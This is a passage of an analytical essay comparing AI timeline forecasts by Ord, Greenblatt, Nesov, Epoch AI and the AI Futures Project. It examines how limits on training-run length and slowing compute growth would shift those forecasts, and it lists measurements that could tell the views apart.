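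A shortage of text could reduce the value of compute as well. Nesov assumes that developers have about 200 trillion tokens of unique training data. His 2028 model would ideally use 900 trillion, so developers would have to train it on the same data about twice and give it more weights than would otherwise be best. The model would have 15 times the pretraining compute of the 2026 model, and using a smaller fraction of its weights for each token would double that gain to 30-fold. Nesov suggests that the data shortage would reduce the combined gain to perhaps 20-fold.

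He expects the gain between the 2028 and 2031 models to be about two-thirds as large on a logarithmic scale and to take three years instead of two. Capability from pretraining would thus improve less than half as fast. This slowdown is much larger than the loss of 2.2 index points, and it would happen even if every pretraining run lasted three months.

### How forecasters treat the limit

Forecasters disagree mainly about what will happen once RL compute can no longer grow faster than total training compute. Few treat run length as a central factor.

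Toby Ord expects progress to slow because RL becomes too expensive for what it delivers. In the abstract of *How well does RL scale*, from October 2025, he wrote that RL's poor scaling "lengthens timelines". His argument is about the cost of chip-hours, so it doesn't depend on how long a run lasts.

In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (February 2026), Ord said he thought RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and then tenfold again, since GPT-4.5 had shown that developers could afford a run of that size. He expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

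**Ryan Greenblatt** also expected RL to catch up with the available compute. In May 2025 he guessed that o3's RL had used about as much GPU-time as GPT-4's pretraining, and that companies had enough chips for about 30 times more. Unlike Ord, he expected scores on programming tasks to keep rising steadily with the logarithm of RL compute for at least another two or three tenfold increases, although he acknowledged that progress might slow once the spare compute was gone.

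Greenblatt did not expect better RL tasks to speed up progress either, because he regarded such improvements as part of the existing trend. He thought fast algorithmic progress would make training runs slightly shorter. He allowed that longer RL tasks might have the opposite effect, but not soon.

His forecasts have since moved earlier. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that automating all AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that broke the trend. In April 2026, Redwood Research published his revised estimate of just under 30% for full automation by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. Recent models had performed better than he expected, and he now expected a large increase in training compute during 2026, mostly in pretraining. He still expected compute growth to start slowing within about three years.

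Vladimir Nesov thinks scaling RL up to the level of pretraining is a one-time gain that moves the trend in time horizons forward by less than a year. After that, in his view, progress depends on how fast compute grows. In *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), he argued that funding can't sustain the current pace of compute growth beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. The yearly figures in the table above come from his 2026 post.

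Of the five, only **Epoch AI** has made a forecast mainly about run length. Its 2025 forecast of a limit around May 2027 is about compute and doesn't give a date for any capability. In February 2026, it also disputed part of Ord's argument.

**The AI Futures Project** forecasts dates directly. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August 2026 update changed its dates only slightly further, but added two ways of estimating them.

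The simplest version uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The AI Futures Project assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2×, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20×. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The milestone would then arrive around May 2028.

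The group also extrapolates METR's time horizons and the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is only partial confirmation, because the same people chose the parameters for each method and the full versions share one model of how effective compute grows. If that model overestimates future compute, all three dates will be too early.

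### Has progress slowed?

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no slowdown so far. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that the best score on the index rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI later scored GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the 15 that the AI Futures Project assumes.

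This counts slightly against Ord's expectation of "a bit of slowdown" in 2026, though he added that the slowdown might not be much. It also doesn't clearly support Greenblatt's April forecast that 2026 would be a decent amount faster than 2025. A difference of a point or two over a year could easily come from which models happened to appear near the start and end of the year.

METR's time horizons rose even faster, but they have become harder to interpret. METR's January 2026 figures imply a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days over the whole series since 2019. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report on training compute, made a forecast in January for the end of 2026. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that it already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

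Claude Mythos Preview reached the edge of what METR's tasks can measure, so a slowdown or an acceleration could now go unnoticed. METR would need many longer tasks with reliable human completion times to tell the two apart.

Time horizons also don't isolate the effect of training. Ord points out that a test that ignores cost can keep showing progress while developers spend more on inference. According to 80,000 Hours, some agents may cost as much per hour as a human software engineer. If part of the recent growth came from bigger inference budgets, that part will slow when customers or laboratories refuse to pay more, regardless of how long training runs last.

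*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the faster trend, considers whether RL is responsible for it. If so, the pace could last only as long as RL compute keeps growing rapidly, which is "probably not much more than another year". The post looks ahead to 2026, so its prediction, like Ord's, is mostly about 2027.

Epoch AI expects the limit to take effect around May 2027, so steady progress through September 2026 is consistent with its forecast. Even if the limit took effect in August 2025, the early end of Epoch's range, there would be little time for the effects to appear. Developers train a model for months and then test it before release, so the first models affected by a limit reached in May 2027 might not come out until late that year or in 2028. Greenblatt expected a longer delay for a general slowdown in compute, which he thought would slow AI progress two or three years later.

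This evidence is a stronger challenge to the stricter version of the limit. If the best run length is about six months, as Epoch AI's May 2026 equation implies with recent rates, developers may have reached it already. Continued progress would then suggest that more chips or better methods can make up for the lost growth in run length. Without published run lengths, nobody outside the laboratories can confirm this.

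If someone predicts a slowdown next year and moves the date back a year whenever progress continues, the prediction can never be proven wrong. Ord specifies 2027 onwards, so his statement can be checked.

### Which dates would move?

A run-length limit affects distant forecasts more than near ones. Suppose compute grows 5-fold a year until May 2027 and 3.6-fold a year afterwards, while software keeps improving 3-fold a year. After May 2027, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year instead of 15-fold. That is 12% slower on a logarithmic scale, so any given increase takes 14% longer. The table shows the resulting delay with and without continued software improvement.

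| Time remaining in May 2027 without the limit | Delay with 3× software progress | Delay with no software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 months | 3 months |
| 3 years | 5 months | 10 months |
| 5 years | 9 months | 16 months |
| 10 years | 17 months | 32 months |

Kokotajlo's Automated Coder would arrive about a year after May 2027, so the limit would delay it by less than two months. Other uncertainties in the uplift method are much larger. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04× to 1.2×, which METR thought was probably too low, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4×. The milestone would take 33 months instead of 21 if the true uplift in August 2026 was 1.2×, and 13 months if it was 4×.

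The limit on training time could affect forecasts for the 2030s more. At the time of the 80,000 Hours episode in January 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in November 2033. If none of them had allowed for the limit, doing so would move that date back by about 11 months. The same forecast had moved more than twice as far during 2025, going back 28 months from July 2031, as opinion about reasoning models changed.

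Greenblatt's and Nesov's forecasts need no adjustment for limits on training time. Greenblatt already assumes that runs will stop lengthening, and Nesov holds pretraining at three months. Ord's conclusion depends on how much capability RL adds per dollar, so a better RL algorithm would change it far more than a few extra months of training.

The slowdown in funding and chip supply matters more than an end to the growth in run length. If compute growth falls from 3.9-fold to 2.2-fold a year, as in Nesov's estimate for 2028 to 2031, and software keeps improving 3-fold a year, the same increase in effective compute takes 30% longer, about twice the delay from run length. 80,000 Hours describes 2028 to 2032 as a possible make-or-break period because of this slowdown. By then AI will already use a large share of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff, so it can't keep growing by taking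 them from other industries.

The AI Futures Project allows for this in its model by having the growth of compute and labour slow over time. If AI doesn't reach a milestone while these inputs are growing quickly, it may take many more years, so a forecast can have a median date of 2028 and still include a substantial chance that the milestone comes after 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, puts that chance at about 20% for the Automated Coder.

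Some forecasts are much more sensitive to run length than the table suggests. If a milestone requires models to practise tasks that take weeks, the minimum serial time could prevent a run from finishing within the opportunity-cost limit. A forecast that extrapolates from programming to management or laboratory science therefore depends on an assumption about training time, even if the forecaster doesn't state it.

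Forecasts of what happens after the Automated Coder are also sensitive to training time, because models have to be retrained. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began simulating the leading model's training run, which made its predicted takeoff (the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing top experts) somewhat slower. Halstead also gave a 25% probability that unknown sequential steps would make takeoff last at least six months. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out safety pauses such as OpenAI's in 2026.

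### Observations that would separate the views

Several measurements over the next few years should favour some of these forecasts over others. Most of the thresholds below are extrapolated from the forecasters' figures and are not their own predictions.

| Date | Measurement | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | METR's time horizon | About 160 hours would match the fast trend since 2024. At the average pace since 2019, it would take until early 2028. |
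| August 2027 | Coding uplift at AI companies | About 6× would match Kokotajlo's estimates. An uplift still below 3× would point to a later date. |
| End of 2027 | Length of new frontier runs | Typical runs well over nine months would count against the opportunity-cost limit. |
| End of 2027 | Yearly growth in training compute | 5-fold growth without longer runs would show that chips had made up the difference. Growth near 3.6-fold would suggest they had not. |
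| September 2028 | Epoch Capabilities Index | About 197 would continue the present trend. About 185 would mean a return to the pace before April 2024. |
| End of 2030 | Largest pretraining run | Only slightly more compute than in 2029 would match Nesov's estimate. Another 4-fold increase would contradict it. |

The projections for the index start from GPT-6 Astra's score of 167. At 15 points a year, the best score would reach 197 two years later. If the run-length limit took effect in May 2027 and slowed progress by 2.2 points a year, the score would be about 194. If progress instead returned to about 8 points a year at the start of 2027, the score would be about 185. Ord didn't give a number for appreciable slowing, but a drop of that size would certainly count.

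By September 2028, the index could therefore show whether progress had slowed as sharply as Ord's argument implies. It probably couldn't show the run-length limit, because one unusually strong or weak model could obscure a three-point gap. Detecting the limit would require figures from the laboratories on run length and chip numbers.

The time-horizon test depends on METR having suitable tasks. If the new tasks differ in kind from the old ones, the measured horizon could change without any change in the models. Adding more software tasks that are easy to check would make progress appear to accelerate, while adding more tasks that need judgement could make it appear to slow. For a fair comparison, METR would have to test older models on the new tasks too.
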